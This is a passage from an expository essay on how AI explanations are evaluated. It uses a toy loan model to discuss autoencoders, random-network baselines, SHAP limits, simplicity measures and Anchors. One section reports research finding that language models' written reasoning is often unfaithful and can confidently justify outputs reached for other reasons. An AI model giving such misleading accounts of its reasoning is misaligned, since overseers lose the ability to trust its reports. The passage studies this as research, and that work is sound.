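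How well these results apply to real networks depends on how closely the invented data resemble activity in those networks. A single change in how often features occur took TopK from almost perfect to less than half right. The experiment also assumes that real activity is a sum of a few features from a long list, which is a widely used but unproven hypothesis. It tests the tool on artificial activity rather than on a working network built with a known mechanism.

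### Swapping activity between inputs

Researchers with access to a network's internals can test an explanation by altering the network's activity partway through a computation. Suppose a neural network has learned the loan rule, and someone claims that a certain group of neurons encodes whether debt is below 20. Researchers can run the network on A but give those neurons the activity they had for an applicant with a debt of 30. If the claim is right, the network should now refuse A. B's income of 95 is enough by itself for approval, so swapping in the activity from a low-debt applicant should not change the output. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the explanation correctly predicts the output.

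*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example of an error that swapping reveals but deletion misses. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Someone who thinks only the first node matters can delete the second by setting it to 0 and see that the output still equals the input. Deleting the first node gives the same support to the explanation that only the second matters. But if the input is 0 and the first node is set to 1, the value it would have had for an input of 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that mentions only the second node wrongly predicts 0. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts the result of every such swap.

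The ten loan applicants with incomes of 90 or more and debts below 20 have the same redundancy. Raising one applicant's debt to 30 doesn't change the decision, and neither does lowering the income to 60, but doing both leads to refusal. In a large network the redundant routes may depend on context, so researchers don't know in advance which swaps will expose them.

Even if an explanation scores highly, an incompatible one may score just as well. The score also depends on how the explainer matches neurons to the variables in the explanation. If the matching can be complicated enough, a network can score highly without working in the way described. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this type can produce explanations even for random networks.

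### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The salmon in that paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analyses made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to succeed by chance. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

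Its first example is BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. The random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and some directions in its internal activity correlated with whether the sentence was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove that result. But a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from internal activity, also achieved more than trivial accuracy, which is harder to dismiss. This is probably because the words of a review carry its sentiment, and random layers scramble the words without destroying all the information in them. The probe would then be detecting real information about sentiment that was already in the input, not something the network computed.

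The remedy is to run the same method on randomised copies of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. If T is the score on the trained network and T₁ to T_B are the scores on B randomised copies, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05, and for many methods this requires no retraining of the network.

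When the test compared trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others shrank. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, another language model, for the latitude and longitude of place names. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the last layers. The trained network does learn something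 about geography, but much of what a probe finds was already present in the embeddings.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. For 100 sampled dictionary items per autoencoder, a language model described what activated each item. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the item.

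In the largest model, descriptions from the trained and randomised networks scored about equally well, while those from the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, descriptions from the randomised networks scored lower.

Items from randomised networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "trainers" or "small", which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, later layers had items that responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues therefore criticise the scores for missing this difference, and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. Language may also be an unusually easy case for a random network. In an earlier study of chess games that they cite, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

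Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder rather than the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On causal editing, which measures whether changing an item changes the network's behaviour as intended, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones. The causal result is more worrying because intervening on a network is supposed to be a stricter test than describing it.

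Comparison with random networks is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes. The result depends on what one randomises. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered, while keeping the trained embeddings tests what the later layers added. Beating the random copies also doesn't show that the network uses the information a probe has found, because probes can detect information that a network carries but never uses, as Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021. If several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, all of them may beat the random copies, and the comparison then gives no reason to prefer one.

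### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is among the easiest explanations to read and the hardest to verify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says such reasoning is typically unfaithful to the model's computation, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), Lanham and colleagues (2023), and Arcuschin and colleagues (2025). It also cites Ajwani and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can confidently justify a prediction that arose for entirely different reasons. Because many explanations fit any one answer, a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

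Swapping one detail of the input can still test an explanation. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess applications, and the model writes that it approved applicant A because her income comfortably covers her debt. An auditor can change a detail that the explanation doesn't mention, such as her postcode, and run the model several times, since its answers may vary. If the model reliably refuses her and its reasoning still doesn't mention postcodes, the explanation has left out a cause of the decision. If the model still approves her, the auditor has ruled out only that detail, so the test can show that reasoning is unfaithful but can't show that it is faithful.

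Some models do part of their reasoning in internal activity instead of words, and researchers have tried to explain how these "latent thoughts" shape the answers. Studies from 2026 by Aswal and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues found that the latent thoughts often did not cause the answers that followed, which casts doubt on such explanations.

### An impossibility result for feature attributions

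The tests above judge explanations one method and one model at a time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete*, in the paper's sense, if the scores for an input always add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

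The loan model shows how such scores can mislead. It refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30. The baseline is all hundred applicants, whose approval rate is 40%. SHAP fixes the features at this applicant's values one at a time, records how much each changes the expected approval rate, and averages each feature's changes over the possible orders.

| Order | Change from debt | Change from income |
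|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then income | 40% to 20%, or −0.2 | 20% to 0%, or −0.2 |
| Income first, then debt | No change, or 0 | 40% to 0%, or −0.4 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The scores add up to −0.4, the difference between the model's output for a refusal and its average output, as completeness requires. The applicant reads that her debt counted against her and pays it off, but the model refuses her again because it refuses everyone with an income below 50.

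Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem applies when the class of possible models is "mildly rich" (roughly, flexible enough). In that case, without strong extra assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, one can't conclude that complete and linear attributions help a user predict the model's response to changed inputs any better than random guessing. The same holds for using attributions to find a change that would reverse a decision or to detect that a model relies on a feature it should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that these attribution methods lead to wrong predictions with significant probability even for very simple models, which the main theorem doesn't cover.

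The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores alone. An applicant who can run the model can instead enter a debt of zero and look at the output, though an attribution can still help her choose what to try first. The theorem does not apply to counterfactual explanations, which state what the model does with a changed input.

### Whether an explanation of one output can be refuted

The theorem strengthens Zukerman's case against requiring local explanations to be refutable, at least for attributions. A falsifiable explanation, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, must yield testable predictions, but attribution scores yield no predictions about changed inputs without an added rule for interpreting them.

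One such rule is the deletion test, in which deleting the highest-scoring feature should lower the output most. The same SHAP calculation for A gives her debt a score of 0.35 and her income a score of 0.25. The model still approves her when her debt is set to zero, so the attribution seems to have failed the test. A defender of the attribution can reply that her debt should have been set to a baseline of 30, at which the model refuses her.

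Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion of being hard to vary gives a reason to distrust this reply. They define it using the quantity

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E assigns to the data it was built on and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases this quantity. In the attribution's case the defender has edited the rule for reading the scores, at no cost in complexity, and can do so again after the next failure. An explainer who states the baseline and the expected result before running the test gives up that freedom, and the attribution becomes refutable even though it concerns a single output.

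## Simplicity and whether it is a sign of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how hard an explanation is to vary by subtracting its complexity from its accuracy, but their formula doesn't specify how to measure complexity. They describe three measures of simplicity and warn that these can rank explanations differently.

### Three measures that can disagree

*Parsimony* is the number of items an explanation names. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to state the explanation in an agreed code. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. On all three measures, a lower number means a simpler explanation.

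Suppose the bank can explain A's approval in two ways. It can name the one customer profile that fits her from a catalogue of 65,536, or it can name two of eight basic features, income and debt. The profile is more parsimonious because it is one item instead of two. But the two features have the shorter description length, because picking each one out of eight takes 3 bits, or 6 in all, while picking one profile out of 65,536 takes 16 bits.

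Kolmogorov complexity can rank two tables differently from both of the other measures. A table of 1,000 loan decisions made by tossing a coin has far fewer entries than a table of a million decisions that alternate between approval and refusal, and, at one bit per entry, a far shorter description. But a one-line program can print the alternating table, while almost certainly no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print the coin tosses.

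Parsimony depends on what counts as an item. The full loan rule has two features but three conditions, since income appears twice. The bank could also define "creditworthy" to mean "satisfies the full rule" and then explain the whole model with one condition. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, and it also depends on the programming language. *The Limits of AI Explainability* points out that changing the language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But an explanation that suits a loan applicant may be only a few dozen bits long, and the fixed amount could easily exceed the difference between two explanations of that size.

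XAI researchers mostly measure simplicity by counting parts. These are the rules, conditions, or tree nodes and levels in a global explanation, and the features shown in a local one, as with LIME's limit of K words. *The Limits of AI Explainability* links such counts to Kolmogorov complexity. A list of r rules with an average of l conditions each takes at most on the order of rl log(rl) bits to describe. This bound is the same for ten rules with two conditions each as for two rules with ten conditions each, though readers may not find them equally easy to understand.

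The size of a tree also depends on whether it serves as a global or a local explanation. If each input passes through ten yes-or-no questions, the whole tree can contain 1,023 questions, far too many for anyone to take in, but explaining a single prediction requires only the ten on its path.

### Modesty

Zukerman distinguishes simplicity from modesty. One explanation is simpler than another if it has fewer requirements, whatever they are, and more modest if its requirements are a subset of the other's. An explanation that cites only A's income is simpler than one that cites her debt and postcode, but it isn't more modest, because the second explanation doesn't cite income. The income-only explanation is both simpler and more modest than one that cites her income and debt.

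Zukerman also reports an older definition, from the philosophers Quine and Ullian, under which a theory is more modest than a rival if the rival implies it. The two definitions agree about lists of contributing features, since "income and debt both contributed" implies "income contributed". For rules, they can give opposite answers. "The model approves everyone with an income of at least 50" has one condition fewer than "The model approves everyone with an income of at least 50 and a debt below 20", so it is more modest by the subset test. But it covers everyone the longer rule covers, and others, so it implies the longer rule. The longer rule is therefore more modest by the logical test, and it is the only one of the two that is true of the loan model.

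*Laws of Physics* (2023) points out that if one theory implies another, then by the axioms of probability the first can't be more probable, however simple it is. The short loan rule implies the long one, so the principle that simpler claims are more likely to be true fails at least for pairs like this. *Laws of Physics* defends a different principle, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, but an explanation of one loan decision isn't a candidate for a law.

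An explanation can drop a condition and still be true. In the extracted tree, B's path to approval requires an income of at least 50, a debt of at least 20, and an income of at least 90. Zukerman holds that an explanation of a tree's prediction should mention every feature on the path, so B's explanation would include his debt. "The model approves everyone with an income of at least 90" is shorter, stronger, and also true. To distinguish this rule from the false one about incomes of 50, an explainer has to run the model on people who don't meet the dropped condition.

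### Choosing a dictionary for a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reproduces a network's activity and how few dictionary items are active at once. The number of active items measures parsimony. Taken to its extreme, this criterion favors an absurd dictionary with a separate item for every possible input, so that only one item is active at a time.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose using description length instead. They imagine sending the network's activity to a friend, and ask how many bits the message would take. Leaving aside the cost of sending the dictionary, which one pays only once, an upper bound is roughly

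$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where L₀ is the number of active items, B is the number of bits needed to state how active each one is, and D is the number of items in the dictionary. Identifying an active item takes log₂ D bits. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active items, but each one costs more to identify.

For an existing autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model, about 65 of 25,000 items are active at a time. With B at 7 bits, describing them takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending the network's 768 activity values directly would take 5,376 bits. With a separate item for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, only one item is active, but identifying it takes about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying two terms that its formula adds.) The autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, though by a smaller margin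 than the paper suggests, and the comparison favors it because it reproduces only 93% of the variance while the alternatives lose nothing. But the formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which would be astronomically large if it listed every possible sequence.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared ones that had the same reconstruction error. When many items from a small dictionary were active, the items looked like small fragments of digits, and when few items from a large dictionary were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the training images. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its items looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but this is a much easier case than language, where nobody can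 recognise the right items at a glance.

#### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, general items tend to split into narrower ones. In one language model, dozens of items represented the letter "P" in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues explain how counting active items encourages this splitting.

Suppose 20 of every 100 passages are in French and 20 are about law. A two-item dictionary has one item for French and one for law, and both are active when a passage is in French and about law. A three-item dictionary has separate items for French only, law only, and the two together, so no passage activates more than one. The two dictionaries reproduce the activity equally well.

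An item that is active with probability p takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per passage to encode. The bits for separate items are added together because Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a reader be able to understand each item without reference to the others. The totals per 100 passages depend on how often the two properties occur together.

| | 4 passages have both properties | 16 passages have both properties |
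|---|---|---|
| Active items, two-item dictionary | 40 | 40 |
| Active items, three-item dictionary | 36 | 24 |
| Bits, two-item dictionary | 144 | 144 |
| Bits, three-item dictionary | 151 | 112 |

Counting active items favours splitting in both columns, because a passage with both properties activates one item instead of two. Description length favours splitting only if the properties occur together often enough, here in about 9 passages or more. If the properties were unrelated, they would occur together in about 4 passages by chance, and a separate item for the combination would make the description longer.

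The measures also disagree about hierarchies. Suppose 20 of every 100 passages mention an animal, and in half of those the animal is a bird. With separate items for "bird" and "other animal", there are 20 active items and the message takes 94 bits. A hierarchy first sends whether each passage mentions an animal and then, only for those that do, whether it is a bird. This raises the number of active items to 30 but shortens the message to 92 bits.

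Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that switching to description length solves several problems, including unwanted feature splitting and the choice of dictionary size. They also say it is still an open question how to ensure that an autoencoder picks out features that affect what the network does. A short description of the network's activity could consist of features that the network never uses.

### Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true

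The usual argument that they are starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation E in the light of data x:

$$\log p(E \mid x) = \log p(x \mid E) + \log p(E) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right measures how well the explanation fits the data, and the second is its prior probability, or how probable it was before the data came in. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) treat simplicity as part of the prior. They argue that fit alone isn't enough, because adding parameters and exceptions can often improve it. A surrogate for the loan model that simply listed all 90 applicants it was built from and their outcomes would overfit, because it would match those applicants perfectly without helping with the next one. Statisticians guard against overfitting by penalising a theory for each parameter it uses, and machine learning developers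 do something similar by penalising non-zero parameters during training.

This argument has less force for a model's outputs than for theories of nature. Scientific measurements contain random errors, and an elaborate theory can fit the errors instead of the phenomenon. The loan model always returns the same decision for the same applicant, so its outputs contain no random errors to fit. The bank can also test rival rules on as many new inputs as it likes, and the prior matters less as it runs more tests.

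Claims about a network's internal workings are harder to settle, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Preferring the simpler mechanism assumes that training tends to produce simple mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect networks that learn to generalise to develop internal structures that compress information about the world, and they think good explanations should uncover those structures. This is plausible, but a mechanism that compresses information about the world can still have many parts. Training rewards correct outputs, and a redundant route through the network doesn't make the outputs worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a two-node network for which the explanations that mentioned only one node were simpler but false. Adding a penalty on parameters doesn't reliably produce a simpler mechanism, since a network can spread one calculation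 over thousands of small weights.

The success of simple laws in physics is evidence about nature, so it doesn't show whether simpler explanations of a network fitted to loan records are more likely to be true. A better test would be to check many explanations of networks by swapping internal activity, and see whether the shorter ones were right more often. Until someone runs this test, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that simplicity indicates truth remains an untested empirical claim about neural networks. Zukerman's view that simplicity is a pragmatic virtue doesn't require any claim about how networks work.

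### Short explanations and the people who read them

The pragmatic case for simplicity rests on the limits of human readers. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that simple explanations are easier to remember, apply and teach, and may lead to fewer mistakes. A complete record of a network's computation on an input is the opposite of a simple explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept such a record as a valid explanation because it is accurate and falsifiable, but they do not consider it a good one, since it compresses nothing.

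If simplicity matters because it helps readers, it should be measured by how easy an explanation is for them, and none of the three measures is sure to capture that. Kolmogorov complexity looks like the worst of the three, because a reader may have to run the shortest program in full before learning anything from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suggest *local decodability* as a possible further virtue, meaning that a reader can look up one part of an explanation without working through the rest.

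Experiments on readers have treated the size of an explanation as several separate properties. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) separately varied the number of lines in a set of rules, the number of terms in each output clause, how often conditions were repeated, and the number of "cognitive chunks". A chunk is a combination of conditions that may recur throughout the rules, whether or not it is named. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants read rules about aliens and judged whether a recommended drug was appropriate. One chunk defined an alien as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing. Naming a chunk can shorten the rules, but it gives the reader another idea to process.

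Ease of use also has several parts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used a model that predicted apartment prices, and varied how many features it had and whether participants could see how it worked. The experiment measured how well participants could predict the model's output, called simulability, by comparing their guesses with the price the model gave. It separately measured how closely they followed the model when estimating the real price, and whether they noticed its mistakes. Someone who does well on one measure may do badly on another, since a person can reproduce a model's arithmetic without noticing that the resulting price is absurd.

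Even a model with few parts can be hard to simulate. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) studied logistic regression in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* Logistic regression adds up weighted features and passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. If a feature has a weight of 1.61, raising it by one unit multiplies a person's odds by 5. For someone with a 0.10 risk of default, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.56 and the risk rises to 0.36. For someone with a 0.25 risk, the risk rises to 0.63. If a risk of 0.5 counts as high, the same change makes only the second person high-risk, and neither could easily see this from the weight.

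In a study with 36 participants, Dervovic and colleagues found that skilled people could not reliably reproduce the outputs of small logistic models from their weights. Participants did much better with linearised versions, which replace the curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. For example, if a change adds 0.31 to the risk in a linearised model, it raises one person's risk from 0.10 to 0.41 and another's from 0.25 to 0.56. The differences were statistically significant, although the sample was small.

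The two versions have the same features and the same number of weights, so parsimony can't explain the difference. They differed in the arithmetic the reader had to do. On public credit datasets, linearised models lost very little classification performance and somewhat more calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies). A bank that adopts the linearised model can therefore explain its decisions exactly, with a small loss in predictive performance. But if it keeps the logistic model and uses the linearised one as an explanation, it tells the first person that her risk would be 0.41 when the logistic model would give 0.36.

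### How exact a short explanation can be

*The Limits of AI Explainability* proves that this problem is general. If an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must disagree on at least one input, because otherwise they would be the same function and have the same complexity. This is Rudin's argument about surrogates in mathematical form. However, the proof guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input nobody ever submits.

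The theorem also allows a large network to have a short explanation. A network with a million parameters that has learned exactly the loan rule computes a simple function, so its Kolmogorov complexity in this sense is low and the full rule explains its outputs perfectly. But nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so an explainer can't use the theorem to find out whether her own network computes a simple function.

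The same paper argues that extra complexity brings diminishing returns, which would support choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. Its theorem says that, beyond some level of complexity, each further bit reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. But this is trivially true once an explanation can be as complex as the model, because the error is already zero. For simpler explanations, returns can increase. Suppose a model approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, and half of all applicants meet each condition independently. A rule that uses only one condition agrees with the model half the time, no better than guessing at random, while a rule that uses both agrees every time.

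Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a limit that also covers models with random outputs, such as chatbots. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every output to any desired precision. For an input x, a desired output y and a completely faithful explanation e of the model's behaviour on x, they prove that

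$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + L|e| + 2\log\big(L|e|+1\big) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) + c$$

Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, so the first term is small when the model performs well. |e| is the explanation's length in characters, and L is the largest number of symbols needed to encode one character. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant.

The inequality rests on a compression argument. Given the probabilities, a standard code can pick out y using about −log Q(y | x) further symbols. The explanation and this code together form a program that produces y from x, and this program can't be shorter than the shortest one that does so. If the desired outputs are complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long. A global explanation must be at least about as long as the longest local one.

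Suzuki and Wang can't compute C(y | x) for real language. They infer that it is large because text generation performed poorly until large language models arrived. Their result also doesn't rule out a short, exact explanation of a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as the loan model. Stating a yes-or-no output takes one bit, so C(y | x) is never more than a small constant.

For systems that generate text or images, they conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application. The inequality applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it gives no bound on how accurate these partial ones can be.

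## Coverage, or how many cases one explanation accounts for

Someone who explains only part of a model's behavior must still decide how many cases one explanation should account for. An explanation of why the model approved applicant A's loan can cover A alone or everyone the model approves for the same reason. Zukerman groups the criteria relevant to this choice under coverage, and four of them are easy to confuse.

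An explanation is more *complete* than a rival if it explains more of the model's outputs. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in an unrelated sense, for attribution scores that add up to the right total.) It has more *scope* if it extends to further kinds of case, such as business loans as well as personal ones. It is more *unifying* if it explains more cases with the same content. It is more *consilient* if it explains more cases, in more than one domain, and includes a statement of what it cannot explain.

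Zukerman suggests that "the same content" can mean the same feature values. Her example is a model that classifies cars as acceptable or not. One explanation is that a car is acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot. A more unifying explanation adds that the model classifies 70 of the 80 cars with four doors and a large boot as acceptable. It names the same features, but also gives the reader some idea of how the model classifies the 79 other cars that have them.

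Zukerman holds that unification implies completeness, which is right if both count the cases explained. She also holds that consilience implies unification, but this doesn't follow from her definitions. A list of every decision on personal and business loans, with a note that it leaves out mortgages, would be consilient but not unifying, because it would have far more content than a short rule and unification requires the content to stay the same.

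Counting cases also treats them all as equally important. Zukerman therefore lists *importance* as a separate virtue, which favours explanations of the more salient cases. A regulator may learn more from an explanation that covers ten mortgage refusals than from one that covers a thousand routine overdrafts.

### Anchors

*Rule precision* is the share of the cases a rule applies to in which the model gives the output the rule states. For 70 cars in 80, it is 87.5%. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) based a local explanation method on rule precision and coverage, partly to fix a weakness in their earlier method, LIME. LIME's scores don't show which other cases they apply to. For a film review containing "not bad", LIME might give the word "not" a positive score, and a reader could easily assume that "not" is also positive in a review containing "not good", where it isn't.

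An *anchor* is a rule that applies to the case being explained and has a rule precision above some threshold τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. An anchor for the film review is "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the model predicts positive". If only one of the words is present, the reader knows that the rule doesn't apply. For a rule R and a model f that gives the output f(x) for the original case x,

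$$\text{prec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid R)}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\big], \qquad \text{cov}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[R(z)\big]$$

D is a source of comparison cases, D(z | R) is D restricted to cases where the rule applies, and R(z) is 1 if the rule applies to z and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the rule with the most coverage among those that very probably reach the threshold.

Trying every possible rule would take too long, so the basic search builds one up.

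1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make a set of candidates, each adding one condition that is true of x.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision by running the model on cases that satisfy them. Spend most of these runs on the current leader and its most promising rival, until one is clearly better.
4. Keep the winner. Stop if its precision is clearly above τ, and otherwise return to step 2.

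The table shows the rules that matter for applicant A, with the hundred loan applicants as D.

| Conditions for "approve" | Coverage | Rule precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| Debt below 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Income at least 50 | 60% | 67% |
| Income at least 50, debt below 20 | 30% | 100% |
| Income from 50 to 89, debt below 20 | 20% | 100% |

The search first picks "income at least 50", then adds "debt below 20" and stops. Limiting the rule to incomes below 90 would reduce its coverage by a third and gain nothing. "Income at least 50" on its own covers twice as many people, but the model rejects a third of them.

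For applicant B, who has an income of 95 and a debt of 30, the search finds the rule "income at least 90" in one step and adds no condition on his debt.

The search looks for a short rule, since short rules tend to cover more cases, rather than maximising coverage directly. This can go wrong if conditions matter only in combination. Suppose again that a model approves people who meet exactly one of two conditions. Neither condition improves precision by itself, so the search may start with an irrelevant condition and end with a rule that covers fewer people than it could. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the search to a wider space of rules, which should make this less likely.

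The Alan Turing Institute lists other limitations. Anchors need continuous features cut into ranges, and the cuts can be arbitrary. If a bank cuts income at 40, 60 and 80, the best precise rule for A starts at 60 and leaves out people with incomes of 50 to 59 whom the model approves for the same reason. The search can also need a great many runs of the model, and may find no suitable rule if the threshold is strict or the model's behaviour is complex.

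Coverage also depends on D. To explain a review, Ribeiro and colleagues generate variants of it by replacing words with similar ones. The coverage of "not bad" is the share of these variants that contain both words, though few real reviews may contain them.

Sometimes an anchor's coverage is the interesting finding. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a question-answering model what animal was in a picture, and it correctly answered "dog". The anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" when they asked what floor was in the same picture.

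In their user study, people shown anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases with less effort and higher precision than those shown linear explanations or no explanation. Precision here means the share of correct answers among the cases where a person felt able to predict. Someone who answers only the easy cases can therefore score well, so the result should be read alongside how many cases people answered.

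### From local explanations to a global one

An anchor explains one prediction, but the anchors for a few well-chosen applicants can together form a global explanation. Four anchors are enough for the loan model.

| Applicant explained | Anchor | Applicants covered | Of these, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 30 | Refuse if income is below 50 | 40 | 40 |
| A | Approve if income is at least 50 and debt is below 20 | 30 | 30 |
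| Income 60, debt 30 | Refuse if income is below 90 and debt is at least 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | Approve if income is at least 90 | 20 | 10 |

An explainer with room for only three anchors would drop B's and still cover 90 of the hundred applicants. The 2016 paper on LIME instead proposed choosing cases whose explanations together mention the most important features. By that standard, A could represent everyone because her explanation mentions both income and debt, although her anchor covers only 30 people.

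Another way to cover more cases is to merge local explanations into new rules. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, describes a method called CFIRE that looks for sets of features that recur in the local explanations of many cases. For each set, it fits a decision tree to separate the cases that share it from the rest, and then it keeps a small selection of the resulting rules. When rules for different outputs overlap, CFIRE needs a tie-breaker. A case with an unusual set of features may get no rule.

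Müller and colleagues instead propose building a theory of the model first and deriving local explanations from it. They turn van Fraassen's notion of empirical adequacy into three requirements. The theory must agree with every output observed so far, do well on new cases, and be open to revision when a new output contradicts it.

The CoBoT algorithm builds a theory out of boxes. Each box pairs ranges for a few features with an output, such as "income from 52 to 88, debt from 1 to 19, approve". CoBoT takes observations one at a time.

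1. Run the model on the new case, score its features with an attribution method such as LIME, and pick out the highest-scoring features, up to a limit of k.
2. Among the boxes that use exactly those features, look for one that contains the case.
3. If there is none, make a tiny box for the case and try to merge it with nearby boxes that have the same output. Undo any merger that would overlap another box.
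4. If there is a box but its output is wrong, break it up into the separate cases inside it and merge again.

To explain A's approval, one looks up the box that contains her. The nearest box with a different output gives a contrast, and the other cases in her box are people who got the same decision for the same stated reason. If no box contains a case, CoBoT returns "not covered". The theory partly satisfies consilience because it marks the cases it can't explain.

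Müller and colleagues tested CoBoT on small neural networks for three datasets. On a dataset about abalone, a shellfish, a theory with k = 2 needed 72 boxes after 1,671 observations. Its boxes covered 89% of held-out cases, and it gave the right output for 87%, so nearly all its failures were cases that no box covered. Raising k, which allows more features per box, often left more cases uncovered. On a dried-bean dataset, with Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, raising k from 2 to 6 increased the number of boxes from 130 to 588 and cut accuracy from 94% to 74%.

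Unlike a surrogate's accuracy, these accuracies don't measure how well the theory predicts what the model will do. CoBoT has to run the model and the attribution method to get a new case's important features before it can look the case up, so the theory organises outputs that the model has already given.

Coverage also depends heavily on the attribution method. On a breast cancer dataset, LIME gave no feature a positive score in 56% of cases, and theories built with it were at most 47% accurate, compared with 98% for the best theory built with Integrated Gradients. Müller and colleagues recommend whichever method is most practical. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that the boxes reflect the model's own reasoning, because the most practical method may not be faithful to the model.

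### Generalising from a few explanations

People who receive several local explanations tend to infer a global one from them. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which users generalised from collections of SHAP explanations, typically incorrectly.

The loan model shows how this can happen when every explanation is correct. B was approved with a debt of 30, and his debt has a SHAP score of −0.1. An applicant with an income of 40 and the same debt was refused, and her debt also scores −0.1. For an applicant with an income of 60, the same debt scores −0.35, and a debt below 20 would have got her the loan. Someone who saw only the first two explanations could easily conclude, wrongly, that a debt of 30 always counts slightly against people.

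Rules are safer because they state where they apply, but a narrow rule leaves most of the model unexplained. Buijsman describes a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on advice about insulin doses. Participants who received rules were better at identifying the factor behind the advice, but no better at predicting what the system would advise. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected the rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision.

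### Coverage and the auditing of explanations

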